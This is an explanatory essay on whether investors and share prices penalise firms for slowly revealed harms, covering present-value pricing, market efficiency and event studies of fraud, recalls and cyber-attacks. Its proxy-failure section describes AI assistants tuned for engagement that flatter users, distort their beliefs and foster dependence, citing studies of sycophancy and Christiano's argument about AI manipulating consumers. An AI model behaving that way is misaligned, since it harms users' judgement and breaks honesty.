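# Whether investors and stock prices punish firms for hidden long-run harms

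## How a hidden harm could lower a share price

Some products do their damage slowly. With asbestos, the textbook case, decades can pass between breathing in the fibres and falling ill, and the manufacturer and its shareholders profit for much of that time. Economists who study such firms ask whether investors and lenders take the eventual damage into account early, through a lower share price or more expensive loans, or only once everybody knows about it. The timing matters because managers have much more reason to change the product if the penalty comes early than if it comes after they have retired.

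### Price as present value

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out in future, and those payments come out of profits. Later money is worth less than money today, since money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. If investors can earn 8% a year elsewhere, 100 today grows to 108 in a year, so a payment of 108 next year is worth 100 now. Applying the same step to every future year gives the price of a share or, added up over all the shares, of the whole firm:

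$$P = \frac{D_1}{1+r} + \frac{D_2}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D_3}{(1+r)^3} + \dots$$

Here $D_t$ is the payout that investors expect in year $t$, and $r$ is the yearly return they demand. For a risky firm, $r$ includes a risk premium, the extra expected return that investors want for holding the risk. *Present Value*, a set of lecture slides from the University at Albany, restates this rule by saying that the share earns exactly the market rate of return at this price. If the price were lower, a buyer would earn more, so buyers would bid the price up.

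Real prices fit the rule only loosely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) describes Robert Shiller's finding that share prices swing far more than later dividends can explain. Economists still disagree about how much of the swing comes from changing attitudes to risk and how much from investors' mistakes.

A harm enters the sum as a future loss. Its expected penalty, meaning the amount by which it should lower the firm's value today, is

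$$\text{expected penalty} = \frac{q \times L}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $L$ is the loss the firm would bear (fines, damages, departing customers, the cost of withdrawing the product), $q$ is the probability that it ever bears that loss, $t$ is the number of years until it does, and $r$ is the yearly rate as before. Note that $q$ is smaller than the probability that the product hurts people. The product has to hurt them, somebody has to trace the injury to the firm, and then a court, a regulator or the customers have to make the firm pay.

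Suppose a firm would be worth 1,000 if its product were harmless, but there is a 30% chance that it will lose 1,000 in 15 years. The average loss is 300. Discounted at 8% a year, that loss is worth about 95 today, since $(1.08)^{15}$ is about 3.17. Investors who know all this should pay about 905 for the firm. With a 10% chance and a 30-year wait, the reduction is only about 10, or 1% of the firm's value, and the share price can move by more than that on an ordinary day.

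The penalty also grows as the date approaches. Just before the outcome is known, investors who have followed the matter deduct the full 300. If the loss then occurs, the firm's value drops by a further 700, compared with 1,000 if investors had never considered the harm. So a sharp fall on the day of the bad news does not by itself show that investors had ignored the danger.

### What investors can know

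All of this assumes that investors have some idea of $q$, $L$ and $t$. Whether they do is a question about market efficiency. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) defines a market as efficient if prices always "fully reflect" the available information, so an efficient market may still contain many firms that do harm. The paper distinguishes three forms of efficiency by the information that prices reflect. In the weak form, this is only past prices, so nobody can get rich by studying charts. The semi-strong form adds all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements. The strong form adds private information, including what only the managers know.

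Competition among traders is supposed to bring new information into a share's price. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* says that traders who see a sign of higher future value that the price does not yet reflect will buy until it does. Bad news should lower the price in the same way, because owners sell and so do short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them to profit if the price falls.

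Fama judged that the evidence supported the weak and semi-strong forms well, but he treated the strong form as a benchmark that nobody should expect to hold exactly. In one study he reviewed, Myron Scholes found that prices fell by one or two per cent on average when large blocks of existing shares were sold, and by far the most when the seller was the company itself or one of its officers. Insiders sometimes knew something bad that the price did not yet reflect. Professional investors outside the company showed no such advantage. Michael Jensen followed 115 mutual funds from 1955 to 1964 and found that their investors ended up about 15% poorer, on average, than if they had held an equally risky mix of the market index and a safe asset.

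Two decades later, in a second *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false" and preferred a weaker one, that prices contain information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earns. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) had already given the reasoning. If prices contained everything worth knowing, nobody would pay to find anything out, so no new information would reach prices.

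In their model an asset's return has one part that a trader can learn in advance, at a cost $c$, and another part that nobody can foresee. Traders who pay push the price towards what they have learned. The rest try to work it out from the price, but random changes in the supply of the asset blur the picture. More traders pay until the informed do no better, after costs, than the uninformed. At that point

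$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}$$

where $\rho^2$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the price tracks the discoverable part, $a$ is the traders' aversion to risk, and $n$ is the ratio of discoverable to unforeseeable variation in the return. Dearer information makes for a less informative price, and once $e^{2ac}$ reaches $1 + n$ nobody pays and the price contains none of it.

For a slow harm, the cost $c$ of investigating might be a toxicologist's salary for several years, or the expense of following thousands of chatbot users for long enough to see how their lives go. A fund will spend that much only if it expects to profit from trading on what it finds, and the profit may take a long time to arrive.

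### Four states of a harm

How a harm could affect the price depends on who knows about it. The harm can be unknown to everyone, known only inside the firm, public but ignored by investors, or public and reflected in the share price.

A harm that nobody knows about cannot lower the share price, beyond any general allowance investors make for unexpected problems in an industry like chemicals. The price falls when the harm is discovered, even though nobody has made a mistake. Evidence on such cases comes partly from archives, which can show whether anyone at the firm knew earlier, and partly from event studies. Event studies measure the effect of news by adding up a share's abnormal returns (the part of its return that the overall market's movement does not explain) over the days around the news.

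If the harm is known only inside the firm, managers can estimate the expected penalty but outsiders mostly cannot. The useful evidence is insider sales, short sellers' positions and the drift of the share price before disclosure. Economists have also used internal documents to reconstruct the calculation that faced the chemical company DuPont. Prices do sometimes move early. Ray Ball and Philip Brown found that by the month of a firm's annual earnings announcement, investors had already anticipated all but 10 to 15% of the information in it. But investors can find signs of earnings in sales and orders all year, and they have very few signs of a disease that takes 20 years to appear.

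Sometimes a warning appears in a medical journal or a regulator's letter and the share price does not move. The price may still be right if the expected penalty is small, such as 10 on a firm worth 1,000. If the price is too high, semi-strong efficiency implies that this should not last, because anyone who reads the warning could profit by selling. Researchers test this by checking whether the shares of firms under a public warning later earn unusually poor returns. These tests face what Fama calls the joint-hypothesis problem, because nobody can test whether a price properly reflects information without a model of how shares should be priced. Poor returns may mean that investors overlooked the warning, or that the model set the expected return too high. The choice of model matters little over the few days of an event study, which is why Fama thought such studies gave the most direct evidence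 on efficiency, but it matters a great deal over ten years.

Once a harm is public and investors have priced it in, the share price already reflects the expected penalty, and later verdicts or settlements move it only to the extent that they surprise investors. Researchers look for this effect by checking whether firms with a known exposure trade at lower values than similar firms without one. If investors also dislike holding the risk, exposed firms should face a higher cost of capital, the return a firm must offer to raise money from shareholders and lenders.

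### Proxy failure

Asbestos leaves fibres in the lung, but other slow harms involve no toxin or defect that an inspector could find. One example is proxy failure, the harm that arises when a system does well on a measured target while the goal it was meant to represent suffers.

Suppose a company tunes its AI assistant so that more people come back the next day. People tend to return to an assistant that is useful, but also to one that agrees with them, so the tuning rewards both. After a few years, users are making worse decisions about their money and their marriages while usage rises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that a measure can correlate with what people value in ordinary cases, yet the policy that maximises the measure may not maximise the value. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that the outcome depends on the measure and the choices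 available.

The example draws on real findings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid assistant. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends, yet they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment covered one conversation per person and measured what people said they would do, so any claim that flattery leads to years of worse decisions is still an extrapolation.

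In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

Users may not notice a hidden harm or complain about it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude is made by Anthropic, which employed both lead authors when the paper came out. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user feedback, exchanges with moderate or severe potential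 for distortion drew more approval than average. In a cluster of about 50 cases where users had plainly taken on false beliefs, most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Customers like these do not sue or cancel their subscriptions, which keeps $q$ low.

A proxy failure of this kind is awkward for investors because the present-value formula is based on profits, and the failure raises profits until it is recognised. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of this argument about AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that profit is itself one of the proxies, which starts out as a measure of value to consumers and ends up rewarding firms that manipulate them. He also suggested that there may never be a definite moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. If he is right, there is no date for $t$ to count towards and no day on which to run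 an event study.

### Two expectations

Some people expect investors to catch hidden long-run harms early, because they have money at stake and a share is a claim on profits many years out. A pension fund that expects to hold a firm's shares in 2045 has reason to ask what the firm's product will have done by then, and a single well-informed short seller can start to move the price without waiting for a regulator.

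The opposite expectation is that investors price only what will cost the firm. If the product of the firm worth 1,000 will do 10,000 of damage to other people, the share price should still fall by about 95, because the formula does not include that damage. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that maximizing market value does not produce the outcome shareholders prefer when they care about others and the firm cannot neatly separate its production from the damage it does. They suggest that shareholders vote on company policy, since the share price will not reflect those preferences.

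In *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, Cochrane and Moskowitz give the modern summary of market efficiency as price equals expected discounted payoff. Both camps can accept this. They disagree about how much of the damage the firm will eventually bear, and whether anyone outside finds out in time to trade on it. The optimist's best reply to the example is that victims seldom bear all of a harm of 10,000, because they sue, customers leave and legislators step in, which makes $L$ and $q$ larger than managers had hoped.

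That reply weakens as the harm gets very large. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a forum essay about AI companies, points out that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Shares in the AI developers now on the stock market, like shares in an asbestos manufacturer, cannot fall below zero. Once a loss wipes out the shareholders, further damage adds nothing to $L$.

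## What share prices do when a harm is revealed

The penalty is easiest to see on the day the public learns of a harm. An event study uses share price changes in the days around the news to estimate how much investors expect the revelation to cost the firm, beyond what they had already priced in.

Economists have run hundreds of such studies, mostly of accounting fraud, product recalls and cyber-attacks. Few of these harms develop as slowly as those from asbestos. Accounting fraud comes closest, since managers can keep it up for years, and it also has the best data.

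### How an event study works

A researcher first has to decide when the news came out, which is often difficult. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied firms that the American authorities pursued for misleading accounts. Shares fell by an average of 25% on the day of the first public hint of trouble, usually an admission by the firm itself, and by 9.6% on the day the authorities first announced proceedings. A study that used only the official announcement would therefore miss most of the fall.

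The next step is to estimate the return the share would have earned without the news. A common method, the market model, fits a straight line to the share's past returns:

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the return on a broad market index, $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the return that the line doesn't explain. The data have to come from a quiet period before the event. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) uses 250 trading days ending 50 days before the news. It also adds two terms to the line, because the shares of small firms tend to move together, and so do the shares of firms that are cheap relative to their book value. Karpoff and his co-authors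 simply subtracted the market's return.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one that the line predicts, and adding it up over the days around the event gives the cumulative abnormal return:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i R_{mt}), \qquad CAR_i = \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} AR_{it}$$

Suppose a firm's past returns give $\hat\alpha = 0.02\%$ and $\hat\beta = 1.2$, and a newspaper reveals on day 0 that the firm's product is dangerous.

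| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.50% | −0.58% | −1.00% | −0.42% |
| 0 | +1.00% | +1.22% | −5.00% | −6.22% |
| +1 | −1.00% | −1.18% | −2.00% | −0.82% |
| Total | | | | −7.46% |

If the firm was worth 1,000 beforehand, the news cost its shareholders about 75. The abnormal return on day 0 is larger than the fall in the price because the market rose that day and the share would have been expected to rise with it.

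Shares also move for no visible reason, so the last step is to check whether chance could have produced the result. If this firm's daily abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the standard deviation over three days is $1.5\% \times \sqrt{3}$, or about 2.6%. Dividing the three-day abnormal return of −7.46% by 2.6% gives a t-statistic of −2.9. Chance alone produces t-statistics beyond about 2 in either direction only one time in twenty, and researchers conventionally call such results statistically significant.

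That is a demanding test for a single firm. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of losing everything in 30 years took about 1% off a firm's value, and news of such a risk would disappear in noise of 2.6%. Averaging over many firms helps. The test then becomes

$$t = \frac{\overline{CAR}}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\overline{CAR}$ is the average over $N$ firms and $s$ is the spread of their individual results. With 400 firms and a spread of 2.6%, the denominator shrinks to 0.13% and an average loss of 1% stands out clearly.

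The formula assumes that firms' abnormal returns are independent of one another. The method also assumes that nothing else important happened to the firm on the same days, which is false when a firm announces poor earnings together with a recall. McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, tried to replicate three published studies and concluded that management researchers were paying too little attention to research design and risked drawing false conclusions.

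### The cost of false accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin collected all 585 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the American stock-market regulator) and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002. They followed these cases until November 2005.

News of a fraud usually comes out in stages. A trigger, such as a restatement of past earnings or the sudden departure of the auditor, comes first, perhaps followed by an investigation, charges, shareholder lawsuits and a settlement. The study added up each firm's abnormal returns on the days of these announcements. It left out the days in between because the average case lasted more than 50 months and about a third of the firms went bankrupt during the study period. Counting every day would have shown many firms losing nearly all their value, for reasons that might have had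 little to do with the fraud.

Share prices were available for 328 of the triggers, and the price fell in 98.5% of those cases. The median fall was 17.6%, but a minority of very large falls pulled the average up to 25%. Prices fell further on later announcements, by an average of 14.4% when a firm disclosed an investigation. Over all the announcement days, the 384 firms with both share prices and usable accounts lost an average of 38% of their value. Including another 40 firms that had share prices but no usable accounts raises the average to 51%.

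Part of such a loss is no penalty at all. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or 150. If managers falsely report assets of 110, the market value rises to 165, and when the truth comes out it should go back to 150 even if nobody fines the firm or avoids it. To estimate this correction, Karpoff and colleagues took each firm's largest yearly write-off during the enforcement period and multiplied it by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. They then subtracted the correction and the legal penalties from the total:

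$$\text{reputation loss} = \text{total loss} - \text{fines} - \text{settlements} - \text{correction of the accounts}$$

| Part of the loss, 384 firms | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the accounts | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Lost reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% |

The paper gives legal penalties as 8.8% of the total, although its own dollar figures come to 8.9%. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus about 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputational losses. In the paper, reputational loss means that customers, suppliers and lenders will deal with the firm on worse terms from then on.

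The table adds up dollars, so large firms dominate it. The average loss was $397 million, while the median was $21 million. The 38% figure counts every firm equally, so taking two-thirds of it would not give the reputational penalty for a typical firm. The typical firm in the sample paid no fine or settlement.

### What a residual can hide

This study estimates the reputation loss as what remains after subtracting everything that could be measured, so any mistake in the other items ends up in the estimate. It includes no direct observations of customers leaving or banks raising their interest rates.

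The correction of the accounts is the estimate most likely to be wrong. A write-off shows how much the assets were overstated, but a firm that fakes its profits may also have faked its growth, and investors will stop paying a high multiple for that growth. The industry's usual ratio does not capture this. With a ratio 50% higher, the estimated reputation loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. By the figures in the table, the correction would have to be about 3.7 times the original estimate for the reputation loss to disappear. That would be a large error, but perhaps a possible one for a fashionable company whose growth was invented.

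The residual also includes costs that few people would call reputational, such as managers' time, new accounting controls and legal defence. If legal defence costs had been as large as all the fines and settlements together, the reputation loss would still have been more than half of the total.

The data also understate some losses, because many firms left the stock exchange before their case ended and their later losses are missing. The share of the loss attributed to reputation does not seem to come from blaming fraud for the decline of firms that were failing anyway. Among the 194 firms that survived the whole process, that share was higher, at 73%.

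If the residual is a reputation loss, it should be larger at firms that depend more on trust because contracts cannot spell everything out. It was larger at firms that spend on research or own many intangible assets, but this evidence is suggestive at best, since neither result reaches the usual 5% level in the main test. Investors are also most likely to revise the growth prospects of these firms, which could explain the larger residual. A large penalty for false accounts seems well established, but how much of it comes from lost reputation is less certain.

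Researchers can also estimate the value of reputation without using a residual. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) models a recall as a sign that the firm has put too little effort into quality. In the model, the price of the firm's product and the value of the firm both drop after a recall, then recover steadily until the next defect. Jovanovic fitted the model to recalls and share prices and estimated that reputation makes up 8.3% of firm value. This figure is the value of a firm's whole reputation, not the loss from one scandal, and it depends on the model being right.

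### The dispute over recalls

Product recalls are closer than accounting fraud to hidden long-run harms, because the product itself is dangerous. They also show how much the measured share-price reaction can depend on the dates chosen.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, ran an event study of car recalls, including 63 from 1975 to 1981. They found that shareholders lost more than the recalls cost, and that competing car makers lost value too. If they are right, the stock market punishes dangerous products quite severely and may even punish firms that did not make them.

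Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalyzed the same data. Car makers recall vehicles often, so the days around one recall can easily overlap with news of another. The three researchers reclassified some of the recalls, restricted the analysis to "clean windows" without such overlaps, and found little evidence of a significant loss.

Most later evidence supports them. In a paper completed in 1988, Bromiley and Marcus found no systematic pattern of losses to shareholders and doubted that the stock market sufficiently deterred what they called dubious behaviour. Stephan, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, examined 201 American recalls between 1980 and 2016 and found no significant average effect over either five or eleven days. In a student essay on 1,165 recalls by ten car makers from 2000 to 2021, Guo (2023) found that average returns were negative but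 statistically insignificant.

If most recalls are routine, the average share price reaction should be near zero. Investors know that every large car maker will have some recalls each year, so they learn almost nothing from one to replace a faulty hinge. But unusual recalls can cause very large losses. When Bridgestone recalled Firestone tyres after a series of rollover accidents in Ford Explorers, both Bridgestone and Ford at first lost far more in market value than the recall directly cost.

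### Volkswagen and General Motors

Scandals at two car makers had very different effects on their share prices. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had installed software in over half a million cars to cheat on emissions tests. The worldwide number was 11 million. A week after the EPA's announcement, press reports said the shares had fallen by 50%, although closing prices in Frankfurt suggest the loss was nearer a third. General Motors had known about a faulty ignition switch, eventually linked to 124 deaths, for more than ten years without fixing it. Its shares fell by 1.8% during a week in April 2014 when the company was under legal attack over the switch.

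If investors priced harm in proportion to deaths traceable to the company, General Motors' shares would have fallen more than Volkswagen's. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because General Motors had started recalling the cars in February 2014. Investors therefore already knew about the defect by April, though the full death toll emerged only later, whereas the Volkswagen announcement was a surprise. Both figures are also raw price changes, not adjusted for movements in the overall market.

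Between 1995 and 2005, newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium exposed several hundred acts of corporate misconduct, from bribery and price-fixing to pollution and discrimination. The average abnormal return over the five days around the first report was −1.4%. For 345 of these cases, there was enough information to compare the size of the fall with the content of the first day's coverage, which gives some idea of why reactions differ.

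The content of newspaper reports affected how far share prices fell, but the number of words printed made no measurable difference. Prices fell by about five percentage points more when the first reports described a formal investigation than when they described its outcome. The fall was about three points greater if the reports included any estimate of the damage or the likely fine, and also about three points greater if the misconduct had taken place in the firm's home country. Accounting fraud brought the largest falls of any type of misconduct.

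The fall also depended on whom the newspapers blamed. When they blamed the corporation itself, the estimated extra fall was 16 points for a firm with no independent directors. This extra fall shrank as the proportion of independent directors rose, and above about 41% it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. One reading is that investors worry more about a fault in the organisation than about a few dishonest employees, but worry less about that fault if someone on the board can correct it.

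Much of this fits Volkswagen. A regulator made the accusation, the number of cars was known, and software in millions of vehicles is hard to blame on one rogue engineer. The home-country result doesn't fit, since the first accusation against Volkswagen came from abroad and General Motors was in trouble at home. The size of the penalty also seems to depend on whether the victims deal with the firm, which the next section covers. These explanations suggest that investors react to signs that the firm itself will have to pay. They don't depend on investors caring more about nitrogen oxides than about deaths.

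### How firm the averages are

Cyber-attacks should be ideal for event studies because they are sudden and common, and their dates are usually clear. Two recent studies both cover listed North American firms from 2012 to 2022, but they leave quite different impressions.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali examined 776 news reports of attacks and found an average abnormal return of only −0.15% on the day of the report. They multiplied this by the sample firms' average market value, $206 billion, to get an average loss of $309 million. That figure equals the true average loss only if large and small firms lost similar percentages, and a few giant technology companies can greatly influence it.

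The result also depends on how many days one counts:

| Days around the report | Average abnormal return | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the report | −0.15% | −2.16 |
| 3 days | −0.30% | −2.22 |
| 5 days | −0.36% | −1.86 |
| 11 days | −0.39% | −1.52 |
| 21 days | −0.19% | −0.57 |

Over 21 days there is no detectable loss. Prices may have recovered, but longer periods also contain more unrelated news, which would make a real loss of 0.3% hard to detect. Individual results over three days ranged from a fall of 28% to a rise of 33%.

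Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, put the average loss higher, at about 0.8% over three days, and yet concluded that there was no statistically significant effect across the market. Their objection is to the usual test. An attack can make a share more volatile than it was in the quiet period, and the firms that suffer attacks tend to be similar ones whose shares move together. Both make the ordinary test overconfident. Their preferred statistic is

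$$t_{adj} = \frac{\bar{A}\sqrt{n}}{s_A\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\bar{r}}}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average abnormal return after dividing each one by that share's normal variability, $s_A$ is the spread of these scaled returns during the events themselves, $n$ is the number of firms and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between them. Even a tiny correlation counts when there are many firms. With 48 firms and a correlation of 0.012, the last term makes the uncertainty about 25% larger. In their main comparison, which covers 126 attacks, the t-statistic goes from −2.43 without the adjustments to −1.03 with them.

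The correlation term may be too severe here, because statisticians devised it for events that affect many firms at once, while these attacks took place over almost nine years. Without it, the statistic would still be well below 2, so the extra volatility alone is enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Attacks may still harm shareholders. The estimated loss of 0.8% is more than twice that of Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali for the same three days, and with so few attacks the data are compatible both with no loss and with a loss of well over 1%.

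The evidence is a little clearer for attacks in which outsiders obtain data. Maréchal and colleagues found an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion per breach, but the median was $105 million. They also report a loss of 5.2% for healthcare firms, though that figure is based on an estimate that is not statistically significant.

The same doubts apply to the wider literature. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crimes by listed firms, such as insider dealing, price manipulation and false accounts. The studies covered some 32,500 crimes in 17 countries. The average abnormal return was −4.8% over the days each study counted, or −1.8% per day.

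The authors suspected publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals favour large, significant losses and leave the dull results in a drawer. If that happens, imprecise studies will report larger losses than precise ones, because only a large loss can be significant in a small sample. In its simplest form, the check is to fit a line

$$\text{estimate} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{standard error}$$

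and read off $b_0$, the loss that a perfectly precise study would find. After corrections of this kind, the average shrank to −2.1% over the whole period, or −0.5% per day. The authors' statement that the literature exaggerates the losses more than threefold fits the daily figures; over the whole period the exaggeration is a little more than twofold.

The correction for publication bias is not fully reliable either. Severe frauds produce losses that are both larger on average and more widely scattered, so a small study of disastrous cases will look like evidence of publication bias even if no results were hidden. This may partly explain why the corrected 2.1% is so far from Karpoff's 38%, but the main reason is surely that the two figures measure different things. Karpoff and his co-authors added up the losses over the whole series of announcements in cases of false accounting serious enough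 for federal action, while most of the 480 estimates concern a single announcement about a crime of any severity. De Batz and Kočenda also found larger losses for accounting frauds, first allegations and crimes in common-law countries such as the United States, and Karpoff's sample combines all three.

Losses vary in Europe as well. Among 96 cases of misconduct at listed German firms between 2010 and 2019, the average loss over three days was 3.2%, or 1.9% without the accounting frauds. A reasonable guess is a loss of a few per cent for an ordinary corporate scandal, and a third or more for a firm caught falsifying its accounts on a scale that brings in the federal authorities.

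### Only the harms that came out

Every number so far comes from a harm that somebody discovered, made public and could date. This selection affects the averages, and the effect is difficult to correct because there is no data on the missing cases.

Some of the selection happens when researchers build the sample. Maréchal and colleagues started with 106,248 news headlines and ended with 167 attacks on 73 firms, after dropping, among others, companies worth less than $300 million. An attack that a small firm kept quiet could not have been included. In the accounting cases, researchers started with the regulator's files and worked back to the first hint of trouble. A sudden collapse in the share price can attract a regulator's attention, so these files may under-represent frauds that came out without much of a fall, which would make the average loss look too large.

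Event studies miss gradual harms for another reason. If doctors come to suspect a product over fifteen years, one journal article at a time, the maker's share price may fall by a tiny amount on each of several hundred days. The total drop could be large, but no single day's drop would stand out from ordinary price movements. Event studies are therefore least informative about harms like those from asbestos, or from an AI assistant that slowly worsens its users' judgement.

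The most serious gap in this evidence is how large a penalty a manager can expect when deciding whether to keep a harm secret. Event studies estimate the loss if the harm is revealed, but the expected penalty also depends on the chance of that happening, and estimates of this chance for accounting fraud differ widely. Karpoff and his co-authors put it at roughly 40% by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of firms that restated their accounts, while a later estimate cited by de Batz and Kočenda is 3.5%. If being found out would cut a firm's value by 38%, the expected loss is about 15% of its value at the higher estimate and 1.3% at the lower one, before any discount for delay.

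## Why harm to customers costs a firm more than harm to outsiders

When a harm comes out, the size of the penalty depends partly on who suffered it. A firm's counterparties are the people who trade with it, as customers, suppliers, employees or investors, while third parties are people it harms without trading with them. Accounting fraud deceives investors and lenders, who can demand better terms the next time they supply money. People who live downwind of a factory may have lost far more, but if they don't buy from the firm, lend to it or work there, they have nothing to withdraw.

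A firm suffers a reputational penalty when those it does business with change their terms. Customers buy less or hold out for a discount, lenders charge more, and good employees leave or want higher pay. Outsiders can sue or complain to a regulator, which may cost the firm a great deal, but that loss is a legal penalty and depends on the law working.

### Profit from repeat business

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep a promise about quality if no court could enforce it. In their model, buyers can't fully judge a product until they have used it. A firm could therefore make a cheap version, charge the price of the good one and keep the difference. Klein and Leffler assume that managers have no scruples about this, so only the loss of future sales deters them.

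Suppose an honest firm earns a profit of $\pi_h$ from each round of sales, over and above what its owners could earn elsewhere. A firm that cheats earns a larger profit, $\pi_c$, once, and then nothing, because every customer has left. Honesty pays if

$$\frac{\pi_h}{r} > \frac{\pi_c}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the interest rate over the time between one purchase and the next. The left side is the value of the honest profit continuing for ever, and the right side is the value of a single payment one period from now. If customers buy once a year, the honest profit is 10 and $r$ is 8%, honesty is worth 125. The firm will cheat only if that brings in more than 135.

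If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, $\pi_h$ is zero and any gain from cheating is worth taking. So buyers who want good quality have to pay somewhat more than it costs to make, a premium Klein and Leffler compare to protection money. The extra profit attracts competitors. They can't undercut the price, because buyers would take a lower one as a sign of poor quality, so they compete by spending the premium on advertising, logos and expensive shopfronts. This spending works like a deposit, because a firm that cheats and loses its customers gets little or none of it back.

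The deterrent is weaker for products people seldom buy. If customers replace a product every ten years, a discount rate of 8% a year compounds to 116% between purchases. Cheating then pays once it brings in about 1.9 times the honest profit from one round of sales, compared with 13.5 times for a product bought every year.

People who never buy the product do not appear in this inequality. Suppose a paint maker saves money by pouring solvent into a river. The paint is as good as before, so customers keep buying it, and the firm keeps both its usual profit and the saving unless a regulator or court intervenes.

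### When people can withdraw

In *Does Conviction Matter?*, Alexander and Arlen give three conditions for news of a crime to damage a firm's reputation in this sense. The news must make people think the firm is more likely to harm them than they had believed. They must be able to reduce that risk by going elsewhere. Their leaving, or the concessions the firm makes to keep them, must cost the firm something.

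Defrauding customers meets all of these conditions. Pollution usually fails the second, because a family living beside a chemical plant is no safer if it stops buying the company's products. Price-fixing can fail it too, even though the victims are customers, because buyers have little power over a firm if every alternative supplier has joined the cartel.

Counterparties may also consider what the crime reveals about the organisation. Alexander and Arlen expect them to react less strongly if the firm quickly caught a junior employee who acted alone than if senior managers condoned the crime. A firm can soften the reaction by replacing those managers before the case is settled.

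### Fines in London

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested the distinction with an event study of British fines. At the time, British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it ended, then published the finding, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholders in Britain hardly ever sued afterwards. Investors therefore learned nearly everything from a single announcement, unlike in the American fraud cases.

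The researchers began with 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange. Only 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed 28 cases in which the news had become public early, seven in which the amount of compensation was unclear, and eight in which the company had changed owners or had other important news at the same time.

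In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the firm had harmed customers or investors, for example by mis-selling mortgage endowment policies or publishing important news late. The other 14 involved harm to third parties, mostly through weak controls on money laundering or failures to report transactions.

| Average, as % of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed (26) | Third parties harmed (14) |
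|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Change in value beyond these payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was 1.41% of market value, about nine times the average fine of 0.15%. In their conclusion, Armour and his co-authors describe the fall in the shares as nine times fines and compensation together, but the multiple is about six on their own figures. When the victims were third parties, the share price rose slightly, which chance could easily explain, even though the fines in those cases were larger on average.

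A bank that has to stop mis-selling also loses the profit it was making that way, so a fall in its share price could reflect lost profit rather than lost reputation. If so, share prices should have fallen further where the misconduct had clearly been profitable. The researchers found no such difference.

The near-zero estimate for harm to third parties comes from only 14 cases and has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so a moderate loss remains possible. The two groups of cases also differ in more than who was harmed. A bank that fails to report its trades properly may hurt nobody in particular, while mis-selling can cost families their savings, so investors may have been reacting to how serious the misconduct was. After Armour and colleagues controlled for the size of the firm and the payment, the industry and the financial crisis, the gap between the groups shrank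 from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5, although it was still statistically significant. In a larger sample of 80 cases, including many they had first excluded, the average abnormal return was −1.3% for harm to customers and investors and still close to zero for harm to third parties.

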